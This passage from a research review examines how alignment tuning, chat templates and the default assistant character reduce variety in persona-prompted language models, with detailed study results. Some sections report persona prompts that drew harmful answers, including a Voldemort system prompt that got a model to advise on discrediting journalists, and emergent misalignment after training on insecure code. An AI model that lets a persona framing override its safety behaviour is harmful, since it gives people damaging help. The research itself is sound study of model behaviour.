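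In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, measured with embeddings. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests and 3.01 with the method, but asking for a list of jokes was enough to reach 2.93. Poems scored 1.90 with direct requests, 2.07 when the model was asked for a list, and 2.39 when it was also asked for probabilities.

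*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found little advantage in asking for probabilities along with a list of answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B scored 92.4% for coverage with a plain list request and 93.8% with probabilities, while GPT-4o scored 92.8% and 87.2%. The stated probabilities may therefore matter less than the model's ability to see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

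Verbalized Sampling can also work alongside a persona. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave models personas matched to the participants in a real experiment, then had another model try to persuade them to donate to charity. The simulated donations came closer to the real distribution when the model playing the participant wrote several possible replies at each turn and a program picked one. This suggests that persona prompts alone left some of the model's variety unused.

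Typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole explanation, because much of the loss of variety often occurs before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at different stages of its training. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came from instruction tuning. With Verbalized Sampling, variety stayed at around 30% throughout.

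Studies differ on which tuning step reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and dataset.

Karouzos and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They measured how variety changed during training in two versions of the open seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The reasoning version, whose instruction-tuning examples came from only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during instruction tuning and another 4% during DPO. The standard version, which used more varied examples, lost 38% and 23% at the same steps. Both ended with between a third and two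 fifths of the original variety.

Instruction tuning can make personas more alike even without a biased rater, because it raises the probability of its example answers. If those answers all have the same careful, helpful voice, the model may learn to use that voice for every persona.

### The chat template

Tuned models receive each request inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and where the assistant's reply should start. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether these markers reduce variety. They gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template, at temperature 1.0. Across nine tasks, including answering questions, completing stories and recommending books, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

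The template's effect can be large. For one set of short stories, the average embedding distance between answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. In another test, a model wrote 1,024 news items. They were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

The dialogue format matters more than the exact symbols. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly, and using the plain words "user" and "assistant" still left variety well below that of a bare instruction. Asking for creativity inside the template didn't reliably help. With a small Llama model, it barely increased the variety of stories, and it reduced the variety of book recommendations.

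Removing the template lowers quality. In a Llama 3.2 3B model that the researchers had tuned themselves, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 39% to 24% without the template, and the score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the added variety may come from off-task answers, because a tuned model given bare text is not getting its input in the format it was trained on.

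Yun and colleagues also tuned a model from the start on plain instructions with no markers. It did better on both benchmarks than the templated model, and its answers to factual questions were much more varied. On two of the three story tasks, though, its variety was much closer to what the templated model produced with its template than to what that model produced with a bare prompt. Tuning can evidently narrow a model's stories even without a template.

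The experiments didn't include personas, so any effect on them is an inference. Because a persona description usually sits inside the template, every persona in a set comes with the same cues to reply as an assistant. Those cues could weaken the persona in every answer. They could also affect all personas about equally and leave the differences between them intact. Comparing the variety between personas with and without the template would test this.

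### The default assistant character

Interpretability research gives a more direct view of the character that the template calls up, because it studies a model's internal computations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they averaged the model's hidden states over the answers that expressed the role well enough, then looked for the directions in which these averages differed most.

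The main direction was much the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default assistant character was almost at the reviewer and consultant end. On the other leading directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

Models given a role close to the assistant often kept the assistant's identity. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it named Alibaba as its developer. After the researchers shifted its hidden states away from the assistant, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. They repeated this with 50 roles near the assistant end, such as researcher and lawyer, and all three models adopted new identities more often after the shift. This is causal evidence that the position of the hidden states affects how fully a model takes on a role.

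A persona prompt should shift the mixture's weight to the viewpoint it describes. The finding suggests that a tuned model may keep some weight on the assistant, which would pull personas together. Suppose the assistant's probabilities for the three metaphors are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the model uses them 60% of the time with every persona. The distance between the nurse and the chess player then shrinks by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2. The nurse's odds of choosing a drip over an opponent also fall, from 6 to 1 to 3 to 1, whereas a shared reward would leave them unchanged. Someone who can read the model's probabilities could use this difference to tell which mechanism is at work.

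If this is right, ordinary professional personas should converge more than pirates and ghosts do, which would be a problem for anyone simulating a real population. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure how much the roles' answers to everyday requests varied, and a model that identifies itself as an AI can still answer as an economist would.

Their results also suggest that the assistant's pull is limited. The researchers say tuning "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. Coding and practical questions kept the models close to it, but requests for a particular authorial voice and emotional conversations moved them away. Prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests drew harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% without those prompts.

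At least part of this direction probably existed before tuning. When the researchers ran the tuned Gemma 2 model's answers through its base model, they found nearly identical main directions. Shifting base models toward the assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. Tuning therefore seems to select and develop a helpful character that the base model could already write, much as the persona selection account proposes.

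### Was the lost variety worth having?

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) suggests that tuning mostly discards poor answers and combines several good ones into a single longer reply. This is a more favourable interpretation than the previous explanations, which all treat the loss of variety as a loss of good answers.

One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests from online forums, with five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers shared more words with one another (average Jaccard similarity of 0.36, against 0.17 for the base model), but they were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model.

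The team then looked for useful content that only the base model had produced. On the open-ended requests, base answers that added something to the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat model had covered. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides more often and more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples give different views, to Overton pluralism, where one reply presents the range of reasonable views.

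The evidence is limited to two English datasets and models of up to seven billion parameters, and it relies on GPT-4 to judge both helpfulness and coverage. The study also didn't cover opinions connected with people's identities, which personas are often used to represent.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the first half of the argument by measuring variety among correct answers only. If tuning only removed mistakes, this variety should hardly change. On one coding benchmark, less than 10% of the lost variety came from narrowing among correct answers, which fits Lake and colleagues' reading well. The share was 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for instructions with checkable constraints. Stories can't be filtered for correctness, and their variety fell by about 63%, but a model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

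Discarding poor answers could explain some of the apparent convergence between personas. A base model asked to write as a nurse may produce a fragment of a web page or continue with a different character. These outputs add variety that has nothing to do with nurses, and removing them is an improvement. A fair comparison would keep only the relevant, in-character answers from both the base and tuned models before measuring how far apart the personas are.

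Combining viewpoints in one reply is a much weaker defence of lost variety when the model is given a persona. Someone who asks a plain chatbot whether zoos are cruel may be well served by both sides of the argument, but someone who asks a zookeeper persona and an animal-rights campaigner persona wants two different answers. If both give the same balanced summary, the difference between them is lost, even though each reply contains more information. In a survey with fixed options, a persona has to pick one, so it can't combine viewpoints. If every persona picks the same option and real people don't, neither longer replies nor better quality can explain the loss.

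## Do aligned models keep less persona variety?

A direct test would give the same personas to a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its preference-tuned version, collect several answers under each persona, and measure how much the answers differ between personas. Very few studies come close to this design, and each omits part of it. Together they suggest that tuned models usually give less varied answers, but most of the evidence is about variety within each persona or how closely answers match those of humans. Much less of it addresses whether different personas' answers become more alike.

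### Colours, animals and politicians

Murthy and colleagues tested whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do, or all behave like one slightly unpredictable person. In their main task, subjects name the colour they associate with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In an earlier experiment with 199 words, people had chosen from 88 colours, twice for each word. The team asked each of its 150 simulated subjects for a colour code instead, also twice per word.

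Asking twice makes it possible to compare the variation within one subject with the variation across the population. If ΔE is the perceived distance between two colours, the score for a word is

d = (1/S) · Σₛ |ΔE_own(s) − ΔE_pop(s)| / √2

Here S is the number of subjects, ΔE_own(s) is the distance between subject s's two answers, and ΔE_pop(s) is the average distance between answers from different subjects. If one person's two answers are 10 units apart and answers from different people are 32 units apart on average, that person contributes (32 − 10)/√2, or about 15.6. The average score for people was 15.82, and every model scored well below that. For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose many colours, while the models used only a few.

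The preference-tuned models generally scored the same as or lower than their counterparts, except for the Gemma pair when the team varied the temperature. In a regression, the average effect of alignment was b = −0.495. This effect is statistically reliable but only about 3% of the human score, so it accounts for little of the gap between models and people.

If the team applied the formula as printed, identical subjects can also get a high score. Suppose every subject chooses between the same two colours, 40 units apart, by tossing a coin. Each subject's two answers are then either 0 or 40 units apart and the population average is about 20, so everyone contributes 20/√2, or about 14, which is almost as high as the score for real people. Some of the drop after preference tuning could therefore reflect less randomness within each subject. The team's plot of the two kinds of variation against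 each other is better evidence that the simulated subjects hardly differed, because the two were nearly equal in every setting.

In another task, subjects judged similarity among ten animals and among ten American politicians, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model grouped subjects by their judgements and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Alignment lowered the probability by a further 0.079, a larger effect relative to the human figures than in the colour task.

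Two people picked at random agreed on half of the judgements, and two simulated subjects agreed about as often or less. But the simulated subjects rarely split into consistent groups, such as one that sorted animals by habitat and another that sorted them by anatomy. Their disagreement seems to come mostly from noise within each persona, with little difference between personas.

The experiment also included a kind of control that most persona studies lack. Besides personas and a plain prompt, it tested unrelated Wikipedia sentences, matched to the personas in length, and the same sentences with their words scrambled. Both kinds of text increased variety more than personas did. On these tasks, then, describing a person had no advantage over adding irrelevant text, which is consistent with Agrawal and Goyal's results with random words.

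Scrambled text may still be a poor way to simulate people. The team found that unrelated text and high temperatures mostly produced more invalid answers. It excluded those answers from the scores, but a model that often fails to name a colour may also choose its valid colours more erratically, which can raise the colour score.

The study's usable data mostly cover preference tuning, although its title says that alignment in general reduces diversity. The team began with five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. Llama 2, the only base model, gave so many invalid answers that the team dropped its pair from both tasks, and Tulu 2 was dropped from the colour task for the same reason. That left three pairs for colours and four for concepts, nearly all comparing an instruction-tuned model with a preference-tuned one. In one pair, the "non-aligned" model, Openchat, had already been through reinforcement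 learning. The results therefore can't show what instruction tuning does to a base model, the step where Karouzos and colleagues found much of the general loss of variety. The models are also old and small, and larger ones might behave differently.

### Preference tuning within a persona

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that preference-tuned models follow a persona more closely but express a narrower range of views as that persona. Each persona combined a demographic group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. The models wrote 50 statements as each persona at temperature 1, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion.

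The study compared models built on Llama 2. Instruction-tuned models supported the assigned opinion in 81.1% of statements, compared with 87.8% for models that had also gone through DPO and 90.3% for models trained with RLHF. Variety within a persona fell. The average embedding distance between statements dropped from 0.522 after instruction tuning to 0.431 after DPO in the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, and from 0.535 to 0.478 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF, had even lower distances at both sizes (0.353 and 0.415), but its developers used different data, so only the Tulu models come close to isolating the effect of preference tuning.

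These distances cover only statements that supported the assigned opinion, so discarding out-of-character statements doesn't fully explain the loss. The loss resembles the case in which a reward for staying in character makes each persona more recognisable and less varied. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure the distance between personas or test a base model.

The models were also tested for whether they fall back on stereotypes when a persona's opinion is rare in its group. All of them did worse with such personas on average. With the smaller instruction-tuned Tulu 2, political personas supported their assigned opinion in 90.0% of statements when it was typical of the group and 63.8% when it was not. Preference tuning with DPO raised these figures to 93.5% and 69.5%. The gap shrank slightly, as it did in the larger model, so preference tuning didn't make this form of stereotyping worse.

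### When people agree and when they don't

Tuning can bring a model's answers closer to people's on some questions and further away on others. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, on subjects from political opinions to moral dilemmas and gambles, and tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of answers. They scored each prediction as

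S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's prediction, U gives every option the same probability, and TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. If people split 90 to 10 and the model predicts 80 to 20, the prediction is 0.1 from people's answers and an even split is 0.4 from them, so the score is 75. In practice, the team divided by the even split's average distance across the whole dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would make the divisor zero. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall.

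The team compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all the options are equally popular. On questions with the most agreement, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. For a question with two options, that entropy is roughly a 76 to 24 split.

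This is a pattern in averages, and we can infer little from it about any one question. In a regression on about 208,000 predictions, the dataset, the model and the amount of disagreement together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects of tuning. It improves a model's predictions by helping it understand the question and follow instructions, but it also concentrates probability on fewer answers, much as expected from the tilting argument. This concentration can cause larger errors when people are more evenly divided. If people split 90 to 10 and the model predicts 97 to 3, it is off by only 7 percentage points, but if they split 55 to 45 and it predicts 80 to 20, it is off by 25.

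The team estimated the two effects with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction. The helpful effect was +6.46 and the harmful one −1.74, so tuning improved predictions on average. The method assumes that nothing else influences both entropy and accuracy, which is hard to guarantee when the models differ in so many ways.

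The team treats tuning as a single step in most of the study, but they also tested OLMo 2 models from several stages of training. The table shows these models' overall scores, averaged over questions about broad populations and about particular groups.

| OLMo 2 size | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
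| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score at every size, while DPO, a preference-tuning method, raised it for the two larger models and lowered it for the smallest. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always hurt, at least for predicting a whole distribution.

The team measured base and tuned models differently, though, which seriously complicates the comparison. For base models, they read off the probability of each option as the next token. They asked tuned models to write percentages instead, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. Some of the drop after instruction tuning may therefore reflect how badly a small model writes percentages.

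SimBench used a different method for tuned models because token probabilities gave them much worse scores, often far below zero. A tuned model can apparently describe a disagreement much better than it can reproduce one in its own answers. Anyone who samples answers from a tuned model needs it to reproduce the disagreement, so SimBench may understate how much tuning worsens their results.

SimBench also uses group prompts instead of individual personas. They begin "You are a group of individuals with these shared characteristics" and describe, for example, American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. A tuned model estimates the percentage of the group that would choose each option. In a persona experiment, the model would answer as a hundred different workers, and the experimenter would count the answers. A group prompt doesn't simulate individuals, so it can't separate between-persona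 variety from within-persona variety. A model could correctly estimate that 30% of workers hold an opinion and still never express that opinion when answering as any of them.

Individual personas might reverse the pattern. If each persona gives one confident answer but the answers differ between personas, the population can still disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that personas will help most on questions where people's answers vary most, the opposite of what it expects without personas.

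Even the best tuned models often did worse than an even split when predicting answers to questionnaires about Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) similarly argues that tuning weakens or removes negative human traits, so people who have those traits are under-represented. A simulated population could therefore vary widely in age, occupation and taste but include no manipulative people.

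Different training data can preserve more of the disagreement among people. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary assistant. According to Hu and colleagues, Centaur improved by keeping the base model's ability to represent divided opinion, while the assistant did well mainly on questions where people agree.

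### Base models and written life stories

Base models only continue text, so they often fail to follow ordinary persona prompts. Anthology, the method that Synthia's makers used as a comparison, avoids this problem by placing a first-person life story before each survey, so that the most natural continuation is an answer from the same narrator (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024, *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*).

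A base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also writes the stories. The team gave it an interview question that began "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 stories from its replies. One narrator, now in their sixties, recalls going to school hungry while their mother spent money on roses. The team considered tuned models completely unsuitable for this step because those models gave short, evasive and vague answers.

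The stories don't always mention the narrator's age or income, so the team had GPT-4o extract what it could and asked a model the remaining demographic questions 40 times per story. The answers give a probability for each trait. If a narrator has a 0.9 probability of being a woman and a 0.6 probability of being aged 50 to 64, the match with a female survey respondent of that age has a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The team then paired each respondent with a suitable story and added the respondent's demographics to it.

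The team tested the method on three Pew Research Center surveys. For one, on food and biomedical issues, they also ran tuned versions of their two main models with the same kinds of persona description. This is the closest available test of the same personas before and after tuning. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where lower is better. For comparison, two random halves of the human sample differ by 0.057.

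| Persona description | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Mixtral 8x22B, base | Mixtral 8x22B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.462 | 0.260 | 0.532 |
| Demographic questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.422 | 0.347 | 0.567 |
| Life story written to fit the respondent | 0.244 | 0.461 | 0.236 | 0.464 |
| Existing life story, closest match | 0.227 | 0.413 | 0.247 | 0.472 |

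In every row, the tuned model's answers are about 1.6 to 2 times as far from people's as the base model's are. One entry is doubtful, because the tuned Llama's results for questions and answers are identical to GPT-3.5's on all three of the study's measures, which suggests a copying error. On this survey, the choice of model mattered far more than the way of describing the person. For Llama, switching from the tuned model to the base model brought the answers about 0.2 closer to people's, while switching from a short biography to a life story brought the base model's answers only 0.027 closer.

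The Wasserstein distances don't show how much variety the tuned models lost, because the measure rises both when the personas all give the same answer and when they disagree as much as people do but lean too far in one direction. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues describe the tuned models' opinions as highly skewed, often toward liberal views, so that skew probably accounts for some of the extra distance. Comparing the variance between personas in the base and tuned models would help separate lost variety from skew, and the team already had suitable answers for this comparison.

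Using a base model isn't enough by itself, though. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller base model, scored between 0.383 and 0.454. On average, it came only slightly closer to people than the tuned 70-billion-parameter version, which scored between 0.413 and 0.462. Small models can probably do better. In *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026), the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.147 on the same survey with a pool of 35,000 life stories, and 0.258 with short biographies. That study supports using life stories, but it doesn't compare base and tuned versions.

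Other recent work finds more variety in base models but tests personas less directly. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a follow-up to Anthology with longer, interview-style stories, reports that base models given a life story vary more in tone, moral judgement and political leaning. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) had models continue each of a set of Reddit conversations several times. In every pair of models, the base model's continuations of the same conversation varied more, both in wording and in meaning. Because this measures repeated answers in one context, it is closer to variety within a persona than variety between personas.

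Even studies of persona collapse often leave out the base model. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) examined eight models, all already instruction-tuned. Its before-and-after comparisons measure the effect of extra role-play training, not alignment tuning.

Few studies test this directly, partly because many commercial developers don't release their base models, and the base models that are available need different prompts. But some open model families, such as OLMo, include a checkpoint for each training stage. Researchers could give OLMo's base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions the same 100 life stories as personas, ask each persona the same questions ten times, and separate the variation between personas from the variation within each one. Using the same text format for all three versions would keep the chat template from affecting the comparison.

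### Training on harmful data

Further training can also damage a model's ability to play consistent characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) studied models already tuned as assistants. Training such a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training makes the model's default character more villainous. Costa and Vicente propose that it also makes the model worse at representing different characters and keeping them distinct.

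Researchers trained four large models, two from the GPT family and two from the Qwen family, on insecure code, and trained other copies on secure code as a control. Each version answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 personas from Persona Hub. It rated every item from 0 to 5, ten times per persona. The temperature was only 0.1, so repeated answers should have been nearly identical.

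Training on insecure code pushed answers to the extremes. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers also became less stable. Stability, measured as the inverse of the average standard deviation, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, so the spread of repeated answers roughly quadrupled. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the loss of stability came from the extra training itself rather than its harmful content.

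The differences between personas' average answers grew by 70%. Polarised answers can produce both this increase and the model's apparent trouble telling characters apart. Suppose four personas originally give average answers of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If training moves them to 0, 0, 5 and 5, the standard deviation between them rises from about 1.1 to 2.5, but the four personas now give only two different average answers.

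The evidence from the model's hidden states is weaker. Costa and Vicente recorded one Qwen model's hidden states for 1,000 personas and estimated how many independent directions they varied along. In the final layer, this number fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. The model's answers clearly became more extreme and less consistent, but a general collapse in how it represents personas is still a hypothesis.

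These results give anyone who adapts a model for simulation a reason to retest its personas afterwards, even if the new training data are harmless. Standard ability tests may miss the problem, since none of the four models showed a clear loss on a general knowledge benchmark. The results don't show what ordinary alignment tuning does, because training started from an assistant that was already tuned.

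### How deeply different assistants adopt a persona

Alignment tuning and its effect on personas also differ between developers. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They measured how deeply each model adopted a persona by asking who it was, whether it was playing a role, and who it really was once it stepped out of character. A score of 1 means the model identified fully with the persona and held to it under pressure.

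When the persona was in a system prompt, which sets instructions for the whole conversation, Llama scored 0.96 and Claude scored 0.35. Claude rarely refused to answer the identity questions, but it usually kept its identity as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes Claude resist such prompts. This is plausible, but they had no version of Claude without that training for comparison.

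If a model keeps answering in its default voice, changing the persona will probably add little variety. A persona set that works well with one model may therefore add much less variety with another, so researchers should test each model separately. Famous villains are an extreme case, though, and safety training may make a model less likely to play them than to play a nurse or a chess player.

A model can also take on a persona's identity without its values. After reading example answers from Voldemort, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as him but declined to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When a system prompt told it to stay in character, it answered the same question with advice on discrediting the journalists.

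The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" produced an identity score of 0.85 but a score of only 0.18 for harmful changes in behaviour. A fuller prompt that told the model to speak in his voice and answer in character raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.64. A short persona prompt can therefore change how a model introduces itself much more than what it does.

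The behaviour score mainly counts harmful answers, so it can't show whether the Marie Curie persona reasons or chooses differently from the default assistant. Most settings also used only eight samples per question, and the researchers describe the project as work in progress. The difference between Claude and Llama is still large enough to be convincing, but it concerns how faithfully the models play a few famous characters. The experiment didn't test whether a set of ordinary personas would also be less varied with Claude.

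## Do persona-prompted models vary as people do?

Models give different answers for different personas, but the populations they simulate don't vary as people do. Personas from the same group usually answer too much alike, and on subjects linked to identity, different groups' answers often differ too much. *The Chameleon's Limit* introduced the term "persona collapse" for cases where differently described personas give answers that cluster far more than people's do, and it has the most detailed measurements of the problem.

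### A population of 1,144 personas

The researchers listed 26 attributes that earlier persona studies had used, including age, country, occupation, political leaning, medical history, hobbies and the Big Five personality traits. They drew 2,000 random combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They deliberately kept unusual but possible people, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

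Eight models then played the remaining 1,144 personas in three tasks. Each persona rated itself on the 44 statements of a Big Five questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas as an impartial observer, and wrote three self-introductions. The team compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans in the public dataset Twin-2K-500, but had no human answers for the other two tasks.

The team treats each person's questionnaire answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space, and a population as a cloud of points. It describes the cloud with three measures.

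Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one persona within a sphere around them that extends to the fifth-nearest other respondent. The human sample scores 1 because the program compares it with itself, but a new sample of people would score lower. A sphere would contain none of 1,144 new respondents only if its centre's five nearest neighbours in the combined sample all came from the original 2,058. The probability of that is about (2,058/3,202)⁵, or 0.11, so a fair target for coverage is about 0.89.

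Uniformity concerns how evenly the points are spread. The Hopkins statistic compares distances from random probe points to the nearest persona (u) with distances from sampled personas to their nearest neighbour (w). In its simplest form, it is

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the personas form tight clusters, most probes land in the gaps, so u is much larger than w and H approaches 1. H is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and closer to 0 for a regular grid. For the human answers, H is 0.57.

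Complexity is the number of directions in which neighbouring points differ. The team estimates it with local intrinsic dimension. If rᵢ is the distance from point x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours considered, then

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The formula calculates complexity from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius includes about twice as many neighbours if the points lie on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. Personas spaced along a single line could therefore reach from one side of the human cloud to the other and still have a complexity of only 1.

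The table shows coverage and complexity on the personality questionnaire. The last column gives Cohen's d, which is the difference in mean score between personas assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low level, divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

| Population | Coverage | Complexity | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
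| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B comes close to the target for coverage, but its complexity is only half the human figure. Its personas cover most kinds of respondent, but their answers vary in only a few independent ways, compared with many for people. MiniMax-M2-Her has the opposite problem, because its answers are more complex than people's but hardly overlap with them. Its uniformity score of 0.50 appears ideal despite this mismatch.

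High complexity can come from noise alone, since random answers vary in every direction. In MiniMax-M2-Her's self-introductions, the persona accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and length, and the rest came from differences between repeated introductions by the same persona. The persona accounted for 51% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's introductions, but these followed a rigid template.

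Some of the human score probably reflects noise too. Ahn, Mao and Lee (*Item-Mean Surrogates*, 2026) used other questions that the same panel had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 38.8% of the variance in how far people were from the average answer did not persist between the two rounds. Part of the gap in complexity could therefore come from people being less consistent than models, and repeating the questionnaire would show how much.

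The human sample is also entirely American, while the personas come from several countries. The researchers consider this a conservative comparison because the whole world would be harder to cover. But a convincing Nigerian or Chinese persona might give answers unlike those of any American in the sample, which would lower coverage without any collapse.

### More personas and more faithful ones

Adding personas did not close the gap with people for any model when the team recalculated the measures on random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. New personas can't reduce coverage, because a sphere stays covered once a persona falls inside it, but they add very little if they keep falling in the same clusters.

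Models that follow the persona more faithfully also vary too little within each group. The team measured fidelity by how well the ranking of personas on the questionnaire matched the trait levels in their descriptions. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a Cohen's d above 6. Qwen3-32B had a d of 13.7. Since average scores on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, this implies a spread of less than 0.3 points within each group, so all the extraverts are almost equally extraverted.

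The usual standard in personality research, where a d of 2 counts as very large, is too strict here. If people's questionnaire scores followed a bell curve, splitting people at the median of those scores would give a d of about 2.6, and comparing the top third with the bottom third would give about 4.1. Qwen3-4B's d of 4.2 is therefore not clearly unnatural, but the values for the most faithful models are clearly unnatural.

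The persona descriptions may cause some of this exaggeration. They state levels such as high or low extraversion, and the questionnaire then measures the same trait. A model that followed hundreds of identical labels literally would produce tight clusters even if it could represent finer differences. Assigning graded levels in the proportions found among people would be a fairer test of the model's abilities.

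Low fidelity is no better. MiniMax-M2-Her, with a fidelity of 0.41, had the smallest trait gap and the worst coverage.

The ranking of models also changes with the task, so a model that does well on one questionnaire may be a poor choice for another. CoSER-Llama-8B's personas used the equivalent of only 1.4 of the five response options on the personality questionnaire, but 4.3 on the moral dilemmas, where it was the most varied of the eight models. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage of personality, used only about 1.2 options on the dilemmas.

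The models' self-introductions included some parts of the persona description much more often than others. Averaged over the models, 89% of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 57% mentioned political leaning, 30% age and 23% social class. The team detected these with keyword lists, which can miss indirect clues such as a job or a neighbourhood. Even so, a simulated society in which people seldom sound old or poor will lack much of the variety its designer put into the personas.

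### Role-play training

Coverage fell in two models after additional training to play literary characters. It dropped from 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B, the version trained on characters, and from 0.64 in Qwen3-32B to 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen-32B. The Llama personas also clustered more tightly after this training, with the Hopkins statistic rising from 0.69 to 0.91.

The training reduced the exaggerated trait gaps, but with Llama, fidelity also fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the range of responses shrank sharply. The personas became less extreme because they became harder to tell apart, whereas people can be distinct from one another without being stereotypes.

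HER-32B continues the Qwen line with reinforcement learning. Complexity rose from 4.6 to 6.8, so the answers varied in more ways, but the extra variety moved them away from the human answers. Coverage fell further, to 0.38, and Cohen's d rose from 9.6 to 11.0. Switching off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning made little difference, as coverage stayed at 0.64 and d fell only to 12.2.

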